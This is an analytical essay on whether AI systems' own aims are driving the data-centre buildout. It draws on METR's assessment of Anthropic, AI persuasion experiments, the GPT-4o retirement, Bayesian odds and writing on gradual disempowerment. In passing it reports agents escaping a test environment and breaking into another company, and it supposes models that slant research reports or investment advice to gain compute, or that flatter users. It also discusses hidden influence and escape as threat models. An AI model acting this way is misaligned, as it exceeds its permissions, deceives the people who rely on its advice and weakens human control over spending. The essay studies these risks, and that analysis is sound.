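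The index is a prototype that Anthropic compiled from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of AI-generated work. The 26% is a share of work, not of chips, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the division of compute as a separate measurement.

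METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence that AI is changing the pace of research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for the assessment. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

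Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company whose researchers work faster would want more chips because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work four times as fast on the same chips, but only twice as fast if the company also doubled its chips.

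Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model in which

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes the researchers ten times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. The value of one more chip rises by the same factor, because researchers have many more ideas to test. If the company had been buying chips until another was only just worth its price, it now has reason to buy more. In this model, the value of an extra chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute, so it returns to its old level only when compute has also grown tenfold.

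Tadepalli concludes that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself, down from the 80% he takes from METR's report. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the chips researchers use for experiments are a separate input.

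No company is likely to follow the formula fully. Ten times the compute would cost far more than most could raise, and it wouldn't help if something else were holding the research back. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's people were struggling to review all the code that Claude wrote. METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. If METR is right, one possible reason is that Anthropic has already arranged to get the chips it needs.

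In this channel, AI increases demand for data centres mainly by being useful, rather than by directing purchases. When Claude chooses experiments within a budget that people have set, the compute it uses is delegated acquisition. Cases will become harder to judge as Claude leads more of the research, because it will also produce more of the evidence about which experiments were worth their compute, and executives use this evidence to set the next budget. A model with a preference for compute could then influence purchases through its research reports without recommending any.

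### Could a model talk people into building?

A model could have a larger effect by changing what executives and investors believe. An executive might ask a model to compare two sites, or an investor might ask whether a cloud company can repay its debts. If the model's own objective biased the answer, any resulting excess construction would be AI-directed. This would matter only if models were persuasive enough to change such decisions.

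AI systems are persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, which involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or human persuader, without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

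The AI systems moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, they narrowed the gap but did not close it.

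Speed and length explain most of the AI systems' advantage. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People were bad at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

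In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave just under 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

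None of this shows that a model has swayed an investment decision. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measure how well models persuade when told to, not whether they would do it unasked, let alone to obtain compute. The people they persuaded were paid volunteers in conversations of about 15 minutes, with at most £1 at stake and nobody arguing the other side. A company takes months to order a data centre, and its finance staff, lenders and shareholders can all object. A 13-point change of opinion that mostly disappears might not last until the decision is made.

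An executive's situation could also make persuasion easier. An executive who consults the same model every day hears from it far more often than the volunteers did, though Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effects last. A long memo full of figures also suits the models' main strength. But an experiment on volunteers cannot show whether different advice would have changed what a particular executive ordered.

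Slanted advice might also serve someone else's aims, for example if a chipmaker had secretly trained an AI planner. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could influence debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. Several of those companies sell compute, so a chatbot that overstates the case for data centres could be helping its maker's sales.

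### Users who wanted a model back

People's attachment to a model can also affect a company's decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who thought of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

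Users' feelings about GPT-4o helped to keep it running for six months, without the model needing any aim of its own. Its warm manner probably came in part from training on users' reactions. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter people, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. Developers who reward a model for pleasing people will tend to get one that people don't want to lose.

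This case is listed in the table as a product people want. The effect on the buildout was probably small, because most of those users would otherwise have sent their messages to GPT-5, which also needs chips. The protests delayed the model's retirement but did not prevent it.

### How much they start, and how much they direct

AI systems now start a large share of some kinds of computing work, such as creating databases. The share of all AI compute that they start is much harder to estimate. An earlier Anthropic study found that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. But that would include an ordinary program that sends Claude a batch of documents every night, so the figure overstates how much work agents begin on their own.

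A rough calculation suggests that AI-led research at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might use about 3–5% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the three companies' combined share of that compute in 2025 at 20–30%. The calculation assumes that all three spend two thirds of their compute on training, research and internal work, as Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic, and that AI leads 26% of this work and uses compute in proportion. The inputs come from different years and two of them describe only Anthropic, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. People would also delegate and supervise all of this research.

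Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI laboratories, even counting those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. So even if AI agents started nearly all the work at these laboratories, people and ordinary software could still account for most of the demand for compute.

AI systems probably direct a far smaller share of computing demand than they start, although nobody has measured it. Agents decide how many tokens, helpers and databases to use, and AlphaEvolve proposes circuits and schedules. No AI system in these cases chose a site, placed a bulk order for chips or arranged a loan. A company that relied on a model's advice for one of those decisions would not normally have to disclose it, so some influence could go unrecorded. Of the channels with published figures, wasteful token use looks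 like the easiest way for a system's own preferences to add to demand, because each job wastes little and customers may not know how many tokens it should take.

For now, suppliers cannot meet all the demand from agents and people. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. During a shortage, an agent that uses more tokens mostly pushes up prices or delays somebody else's work. The extra demand leads to a new data centre only if executives expect it to last and decide to build for it.

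## Is the boom itself evidence that AI systems are directing it?

No published record shows an AI system ordering a data centre for its own purposes. Some people still take the speed of the buildout as a sign that AI systems are directing it. They reason that capable AI systems would seek compute and that compute is accumulating faster than ever, so AI systems must be seeking it.

Pedersen, in *The King and the Wizard*, states the strongest form of the premise about AI systems: "Any sufficiently capable AI would seek compute". Instrumental convergence doesn't support quite so strong a claim, and Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that capability alone does not establish a universal tendency to accumulate resources. The premise about speed is true. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used data on 500 large AI computing clusters and found that the hardware cost of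 the leading ones grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and their power needs doubled every year.

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Someone training for a marathon would buy running shoes, but you can't infer that a neighbour who buys running shoes is training for one. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. The argument would work if AI systems were the only ones with a reason to gather compute, but companies have reasons too.

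*Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the writer Nicholas Carr on Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI system that turns all available resources into paperclips. In Carr's reading, the story is "about people making AIs", and people are the ones consuming the world's resources for a single purpose. That would produce the same construction sites as a buildout directed by AI systems.

### How far should the boom move the odds?

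An observation can support an explanation without proving it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the amount of support:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the boom under AI direction ÷ probability of the boom under human incentives)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. "AI direction" means that AI systems' own objectives determine a substantial part of the spending, and "human incentives" means that they do not. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

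Suppose that, before looking at the spending, you put the odds that AI systems are directing the buildout at 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a boom like this one had a 90% chance of happening under human incentives alone, and a 95% chance if AI systems were pushing for it too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so seeing the boom raises the odds to about 1 to 947, and the probability from 0.100% to 0.105%.

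| Assumption | Boom under human incentives | Boom under AI direction | Likelihood ratio | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1 to 947 |
| AI direction makes a boom certain | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1 to 900 |
| People alone had an even chance of producing it | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1 to 526 |
| People alone would rarely produce it | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 1 to 105 |
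| People alone would almost never produce it | 0.01 | 0.95 | 95 | 1 to 11 |
| A hidden system might well avoid a conspicuous boom | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 to 1,800 |
| Starting case, but with odds of 1 to 10 beforehand | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1 to 9.5 |

Greater confidence that AI systems would want a boom makes little difference, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The result depends much more on how likely the boom would be without them. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach even odds only if they thought human incentives had less than one chance in a thousand of producing the boom. That is hard to defend, since investors put large sums into railways and telecoms without any help from AI. Someone who starts at 1 to 10 still ends up far more suspicious than someone who starts at 1 to 1,000, but that suspicion comes almost entirely from whatever justified the starting odds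 rather than from the boom.

The ratio can stay at 1.06 even if 0.90 is far too high, as it may seem given that almost nobody in 2019 expected a bill of more than $700 billion for 2026. A more exact description of the boom is less probable under both explanations. For example, the chance that the 2026 bill would fall between $700 billion and $750 billion might be 0.018 under human incentives and 0.019 under AI direction, which gives the same ratio.

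The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself. A fair shuffle makes any particular order of a pack of cards very improbable, yet the order you are dealt is normally no reason to suspect the dealer. You also need to know whether cheating would have made that order more likely. Sober therefore treats evidence as comparative, meaning that an observation can only favour one hypothesis over another.

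### What could AI systems do when people placed the orders?

AI systems cannot have directed decisions that people made before any such system could do so. The history of the buildout is therefore better evidence of who is driving it than its size is.

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. The table lists these estimates beside the most powerful AI cluster that Pilz and colleagues could identify at each date. The time horizon for GPT-2 comes from a short press summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

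| Date | Most powerful known AI cluster | AI chips | Hardware cost | A leading model of the time | Its time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 28,000 | $200 million | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| June 2023 | Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 38,000 | $600 million | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| June 2024 | A Meta cluster | 25,000 | $900 million | GPT-4o | about 5 minutes |
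| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |

Progress since then has been quick. METR puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at more than five. These estimates are very uncertain. The range for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve, and METR later corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. The press summary gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

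The timing counts against AI direction of the early buildout about as strongly as evidence of this kind can. GPT-2 could continue a paragraph but not carry out a plan. The American government had built the Summit supercomputer for scientific research, and in 2019 governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data. Those data cover only 10–20% of the world's total and may overrepresent public machines, which are easier to find. Developers had been increasing the compute used to train notable models four- or fivefold a year since 2010, long before any model could advise them.

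The dates also make it very unlikely that AI systems deliberately directed the decisions of 2023 to early 2025. The cost of the leading cluster rose nearly eightfold between June 2024 and March 2025, and xAI must have ordered many of the chips for Colossus months before March. Kube-Dojo's *The Infinite Datacenter* dates Meta's $10 billion project in Louisiana to December 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on Stargate over four years. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, failed about half the time on programming tasks that take a person an hour. A model at that level could not have run a months-long campaign involving the boards, lenders and suppliers of several companies.

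AI companies do use some models internally before they release them. But METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so in early 2023 a secret model six months ahead of GPT-4 would have had a horizon of about nine minutes. An AI system could have planned and directed the buildout at that time only if it was many years ahead of anything public. Having to assume such a system without evidence makes this explanation less likely from the start.

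A system's time horizon also affects whether it would gain anything from seeking compute. *Why AIs aren't power-seeking yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares two people who could both use money. Someone with thirty years to reform a government might sensibly spend the first five getting rich, but someone organising a party for next Friday would not found a company to pay for it, because it would not earn anything in time. Similarly, a data centre that takes more than a year to build is no use to a system trying to finish a two-hour job.

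Two details weaken this argument. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the measure reflects how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. An agent could work for weeks on a series of short tasks. The LessWrong essay also notes that all copies of a model might share a goal, in which case a copy that runs for an hour could have reason to gather resources for later copies.

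GPT-4 could have given an executive an overoptimistic answer about data centres in a few seconds, without any long plan. The timing therefore rules out a campaign much more firmly than it rules out a small bias in what executives read. But such a bias could have mattered in 2023 only if executives had relied on a model when placing their largest orders, and no record suggests that they did.

Timing can't rule out AI direction of more recent decisions, including Amazon's and Alphabet's increases to their 2026 plans, the budgets companies are now preparing for 2027, and Anthropic's latest compute contracts. People made or are making these decisions with models that can finish tasks lasting many hours, at companies where agents do much of the technical work. This shows only that some influence was possible. Even if it occurred, people had already begun the boom, and part of this year's spending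 pays for commitments from earlier years.

Spending and capability have also risen together. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which products such as GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot attracted investment, which paid for larger clusters. Those clusters produced better models, which brought in more users and more investment. If AI systems were directing the buildout, spending and capability would rise together in much the same way, so the correlation barely favours either explanation.

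### A system that only has to be useful

Reid, in *An "Observatory" For a Shy Super AI?*, imagines a superintelligent system that stays hidden and manipulates people into building the machines it wants. The system focuses on the leaders of AI companies and makes hundred-billion-dollar clusters look like the "mundanely obvious next step". Reid presents this as a thought experiment, but he points to a real change. Ten years ago, several of these leaders took the dangers of AI very seriously, and nobody was planning to multiply investment in a half-proven technology by 200. He says railways and telephone networks eventually cost as much, but their builders took far longer to reach that level of spending.

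If people would hardly ever do this unprompted, the rows in the odds table with low probabilities under human incentives would apply. But a 200-fold increase is less strange than it first looks, because it takes a little over eight years at the 1.9-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues measured, and each year a board has to approve only the next step. The leaders' change of mind also has ordinary explanations. ChatGPT showed that customers would pay, and a cautious company that stopped building would have left those customers to its rivals.

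A stronger objection is that an AI system seeking more data centres could pursue them without manipulating anyone, simply by doing good work, because satisfied customers pay for chips. Customers would sign contracts, executives would place orders, and every document would record a normal business decision. Hidden direction of this kind would look exactly like the current boom, so nobody could rule it out just because the spending looks ordinary.

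In many versions of this story, though, the system causes chip orders without directing them, because it would work just as well even if its work didn't affect them. But a system that worked well in order to get compute would have less reason to do so if it learned that its work no longer affected chip orders.

Unless somebody observes a difference like that, the spending does not support the idea of hidden direction. If hidden direction and ordinary business predict the same spending, the likelihood ratio is 1, and odds of 1 to 1,000 stay the same. Someone making the objection can reasonably say that the boom does not refute hidden direction, but cannot also cite it as evidence. The boom could even count slightly against hidden direction, because a system trying to avoid discovery might have preferred a slower buildout that attracted less attention. In the table's row for a hidden system,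 the odds fall to 1 to 1,800.

A similar problem arises in the philosophical debate about Intelligent Design, the view that a designer is responsible for features of living things that biologists attribute to evolution. Sober argues that a theory that makes no predictions cannot be tested, and that criticising one theory does not by itself confirm its rival. Lutz (2011), in *On Likelihoodism and Intelligent Design*, replies that Sober relies on a contentious unstated premise, and that under Sober's own assumptions neither claim holds for Intelligent Design and evolution.

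Their disagreement matters if the idea of hidden direction is too vague to give a probability for any level of spending. It does not help the version in which the system only has to be useful. Any level of spending is as probable under that version as under ordinary business, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.

The explanations do differ on a few observations, such as a purchase that serves no responsible person's interest. Suppose auditors discover that a company has leased a large site for which it has no customers, on worse terms than the alternatives, and that none of its managers would have wanted the site if they had seen the full figures. Mistakes and fraud also produce orders like this, so suppose the discovery has a 2% chance under human incentives and a 40% chance under AI direction. The likelihood ratio is 20, which would raise the odds of AI direction from 1 to 1,000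 to 1 to 50, so this one lease would be much stronger evidence for it than $700 billion of ordinary orders.

With the same numbers, an audit that finds nothing lowers the odds to about 1 to 1,630. The change is modest because a careful system might leave nothing to find. It also depends on the auditors looking closely enough to notice a pointless lease. A company's usual auditors check whether its accounts are accurate, and accounts can be accurate even when they include such a lease.

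The explanations also predict different advice from AI models. As with the chip planner, researchers could change one fact at a time, such as whether a proposed building would house AI models or frozen food. If a model consistently preferred the AI data centre when the expected profit was the same, it might have a bias towards compute, or it might have learned the business press's enthusiasm for AI. Only a bias towards compute should grow when the model expects to use the compute itself.

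The largest companies are reluctant to cut their plans when share prices fall, but this is poor evidence that AI systems are directing the buildout, since confident or frightened executives would do the same.

### The opposite mistake

If profit and competition explain the spending well enough, the boom isn't evidence either way about whether AI systems tend to seek compute. Suppose you see wet grass in the morning and suspect that it rained, then learn that the sprinkler ran all night. The chance of rain falls back to what the forecast gave, but no lower.

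Whether AI systems tend to seek resources is a separate question from whether they directed this boom, and the evidence about that tendency comes from tests and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in a chain of events does not automatically support the whole chain. Likewise, a missing step in one chain leaves other chains possible. AI systems could have had no part in ordering today's data centres and still tend to seek resources, which would matter if people gave them more authority.

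*Why AIs aren't power-seeking yet* separates the ability to gather resources from the inclination to gather them for goals that people don't share. On ability, it argues that models of the GPT-5 period rarely gathered resources because they would probably have failed, and because their tasks were too short for the effort to be worthwhile. Both reasons have since become weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into another company, whereas the essay says that Claude could not realistically break out of its machine and escape onto the internet. Time horizons have also grown several times longer since GPT-5.

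An agent has more reason to seek extra compute when its job is longer. Suppose it needs three days to obtain the compute, which then doubles its speed. A job that would have taken *T* days now takes 3 + *T* ÷ 2, which is less than *T* only if *T* is more than six. Obtaining the compute would add almost three days to a two-hour job but save almost a year on a two-year project. This incentive doesn't establish what a particular model would do, because an agent that accepted its owner's limits would still have to ask first.

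As Thompson also noted, developers have commercial reasons to strengthen the ability deliberately. The essay is much less certain about inclination. Its examples show that models can pursue goals they know their developers do not want, but not how often this happens. It compares these examples with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. An alien who knew only about those experiments would badly underestimate how peaceful people usually are.

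AI systems will probably have more opportunity to influence later purchases. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR found they have since 2019, models would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2028. At the faster rate since 2023, they would reach it in the summer of 2027. These dates could easily be wrong, and METR's tasks are much tidier than negotiating a lease or persuading a bank. But Anthropic's compute commitments run to 2045, and models far more capable than those that existed when the boom began will help its managers decide whether to extend, replace or sell that capacity.

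## If the outcome is the same, does it matter who is directing?

AI systems may gain more say over computing capacity by 2045, and people's original reasons for building it might then seem unimportant. A data centre uses the same land, water and electricity whether a company built it to serve customers or an AI system persuaded the company to build it. Some writers argue that machines, or the economy that produces them, can escape human control without directing any purchases.

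### Machines that grow through human hands

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler compared the history of machines with the evolution of animals. People keep and improve the machines they find useful and abandon the rest, so human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things. Butler thought watches might one day replace larger clocks entirely. This process doesn't require machines to have intentions, and he imagined their descendants as perfectly calm beings that want nothing. People would feed and repair them out of self-interest.

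Butler's machines direct nothing under the test set out earlier, because they have no aims that could be changed, yet they end up in charge. An electrician who wires a data centre for her wages, a manager who orders its chips for profit and a customer who wants an essay corrected could all contribute to such an outcome without intending it.

Butler ended by calling on people to destroy every machine, and wrote that if they could not, their servitude had already begun. But being unable to give something up shows dependence, which isn't enough to show servitude. Most people would starve without farming, but this doesn't make farmers the servants of wheat. People who depend on machines in general can still choose between particular machines, and in Butler's own account they do so all the time.

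In *Machinic Desire* (1993), the British philosopher Nick Land leaves much less room for human choice. He dismisses greed as an obsolete psychological idea. To him, a financier trying to double $10 billion is part of an impersonal process driven by positive feedback, in which each change causes more change in the same direction. He calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that builds itself from its enemy's resources. In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona interprets this as claiming that causes can work backwards in time, and reports Land's long-held belief that "capitalism is AI".

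The buildout can be self-fulfilling without backwards causation. Investors who expect valuable AI in 2030 pay for chips today, and the chips make valuable AI more likely. But these investors are acting on a forecast they hold now, which may be wrong and which they can abandon. e-flux's *Escape Velocities* criticises Land on similar grounds, arguing that capitalism has produced slightly better gadgets and political inertia instead of the acceleration he described, and that this makes room for politics again. The complaint about gadgets looks dated given this year's spending. The point about politics is stronger, because people may be able to redirect a feedback loop that can stall, and lenders slowed this one when they changed their terms in autumn 2026.

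In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang responded to Elon Musk's warning about an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the whole planet in strawberry fields. In the extracts reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), Chiang replies that technology companies already pursue growth in this single-minded way. Their managers can presumably ask whether a plan is a good idea, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He later said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it against us, according to NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

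In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts Chiang's comparison of companies to superintelligent AI but denies that it counts against AI risk. He argues that people at Facebook know its users value offline friendships, but the company's incentives give it no reason to act on that knowledge. A superintelligent system might likewise understand human values and ignore them. Alexander adds that fusion power plants would resemble stars, which is no reason to think that nobody will ever build one. Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism, so this answers only part of his essay. Chiang's remark about managers matters more for the buildout, because governments can change what a market rewards.

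### Losing control without a takeover

More recent writers have turned the idea into arguments with checkable premises. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction, though no single person or AI system causes it. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes his definition of a robust agent-agnostic process as one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". His more obvious examples are wars and economies.

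For data centres, the argument starts with economic roles such as chip supplier, lender and cloud provider. When a company gives up a profitable role, a competitor takes it over. Replacing a reckless company with a careful one, or a human manager with an AI system, therefore changes who does the work but not how much gets done. If the process as a whole harms people, fixing each participant separately may not help.

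Some evidence supports the premise about roles. *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for limits on construction, notes that Microsoft pulled back on several projects and that investment elsewhere continued. But this would also happen if the other companies had better prospects.

Critics of Critch ask where the harm would come from if each automated company really served its shareholders, since such a company could automate and trade as efficiently as any other and so would survive competition. The answer depends on whether serving people puts a company at a disadvantage that its rivals can avoid. If it doesn't, making each company serve its shareholders is enough to prevent the harm. If it makes a company fall 5% further behind an initially equal rival each year, the company will be about half its rival's size after 14 years.

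*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route, in which growing reliance on AI may erode human influence, as Lo and Zhao (2026) summarise it in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because employers need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, employers and states no longer need people and lose a reason to treat them well. Losing influence in one area then makes losing it in others more likely. For example, a company that earns its money without workers can spend some of it on changing the laws that protect them.

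Good treatment probably depends less on being needed than this argument assumes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote and the law protects their savings. However, pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day, so their treatment is weaker evidence of how people would fare in a society where hardly anyone works.

*Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives its author's own view, argues that people will willingly hand important systems over to AI because it is useful. In 2016 Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and savings like that soon become the standard everyone expects. Since people connect the most capable AI to whatever makes money or saves lives, a system powerful enough to be dangerous would probably already be running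 much of the economy.

The essay then argues that careful users will lose to careless ones. Its example is two investment firms with equally good AI. One has staff who study every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Suppose a trade earns $100 on average, and the careful firm makes 100 trades a day while the careless one makes 1,000. The careless firm stays ahead unless its mistakes cost more than $90,000 a day. Even then, it can stay ahead if clients or taxpayers bear most of the loss, so a law that made the firm pay would weaken the premise that careful users lose.

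Turning AI off would also require many people to agree. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The more people use a technology, the more they lose by giving it up. If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it would mean 100 more deaths a week.

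This part of the argument does not distinguish AI in general from particular AI systems. The essay itself observes that AI makes it cheaper to change software and that most users switch when something better appears. A hospital that cannot do without AI might still replace one company's model with another's in an afternoon. Being able to switch protects people against a fault in a single model, but not against one that all the leading models share.

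### If AI revenue halved

Even if these writers are right about the outcome we could reach, people trying to change that outcome need to know what is driving the spending now. Suppose AI companies' revenue halves and everyone expects it to stay that low.

If investors and executives direct the spending, they will compare the lower revenue with the price of new equipment. In the earlier example, $40 billion of equipment lasts five years and must earn about $10.6 billion a year after running costs to return 10%. It earns that if customers pay $16 billion a year to use it and it costs $5.4 billion a year to run. If revenue falls to $8 billion, only $2.6 billion is left. At a 10% return, five years of that income is worth about $9.9 billion today, so the company would not buy the same equipment again unless its price fell by about three quarters. It would still run its existing machines, because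 they bring in more than they cost to run. Some construction would also continue for a while, since the company has signed contracts and half-finished buildings are worth little.

If an AI system directs part of the spending, the result depends on how strongly it prefers compute. The biased chip planner from earlier ordered 120,000 chips when the right order was 100,000. If expected demand halves, the right order becomes 50,000 and the same planner asks for 60,000. Both orders fall by half, so a fall in spending would not prove that no AI system was pushing it up. A planner that wanted 120,000 chips whatever the demand might instead argue that the slump was temporary, or propose moving the spare chips to research. But it would still need managers to believe it and the company to have the money.

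If competition drives the spending, a small shock may change nothing. In the earlier game between two companies, each gained by building whether or not the other did. If expansion still costs $8 billion but the market shrinks, that remains true until the market has lost 27% of its value. Between that point and a loss of one third, each company builds only if it expects the other to. Once the market has lost more than a third, neither builds. If revenue halved, the race would therefore stop quite suddenly. But if weak demand also halved the price of chips and construction, every amount in the game would halve, and the race would start again.

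| What directs the spending | What happens when revenue halves | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and executives | New orders fall to what the lower revenue can repay | Prices and taxes |
| AI systems with a mild preference for compute | Orders halve but remain a fifth too high | Removing the preference and checking forecasts independently |
| AI systems with a strong preference for compute | Orders fall too little, until money runs out or managers refuse | Taking away the systems' influence over budgets |
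| Competition | Building continues after a small shock and stops after a large one | A rule that binds every competitor |

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a tax on AI computation, which would give the public some of the profit and make companies pay more of the energy and environmental costs. In the example before the slump, a tax of 10% of revenue would take $1.6 billion a year. If the company could not raise its prices, its return would fall from 10% to about 4%, and it would cancel the order.

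The same kind of measure has to be much stronger to end a race. In the two-company game, a construction tax would stop both companies from building only if it raised the price of expansion from $8 billion to more than $12 billion. A smaller tax would raise money, but both would keep building. A rule limiting both companies would work directly, and each would end up with $10 billion instead of $6 billion. But customers would have less compute and might pay more for it, so a limit agreed between the companies could be an ordinary cartel. A government would need a reason for the rule other than the companies' profits.

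Taxes also fail to remove an AI system's bias. Suppose a tax adds a quarter of the cost of an idle chip to the price of every chip the planner orders. Before the slump, the right order falls from 100,000 chips to 93,750, and the biased planner's order falls from 120,000 to 113,750. The company buys fewer chips, but still 20,000 too many. To remove the surplus, engineers would have to find the preference, or managers would have to stop relying on the planner. Restraining AI systems would be just as ineffective if investors were driving the spending, because executives could place the same orders using a spreadsheet.

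### Who answers for the harm?

The cause of the spending also affects whom people can hold responsible. Suppose a utility builds a gas plant for a data centre, the data centre never opens, and households pay for the plant through their electricity bills. If executives ordered the data centre for profit, the households paid for a risk the company took, and a contract could have required the company to cover the cost. The AI Now Institute reports that the industry has fought such obligations in Georgia and Ohio.

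If an AI system's bias led to the order, a court cannot recover the money from the system, which owns nothing. It would have to seek the money from the people who gave the system influence, the developers who trained it, or both. Managers who ignored a warning about the bias would deserve more blame than managers whose careful checks had missed it. The company might have to pay in either case, as an employer often does for an employee's mistake, so people can decide who pays without settling who is to blame.

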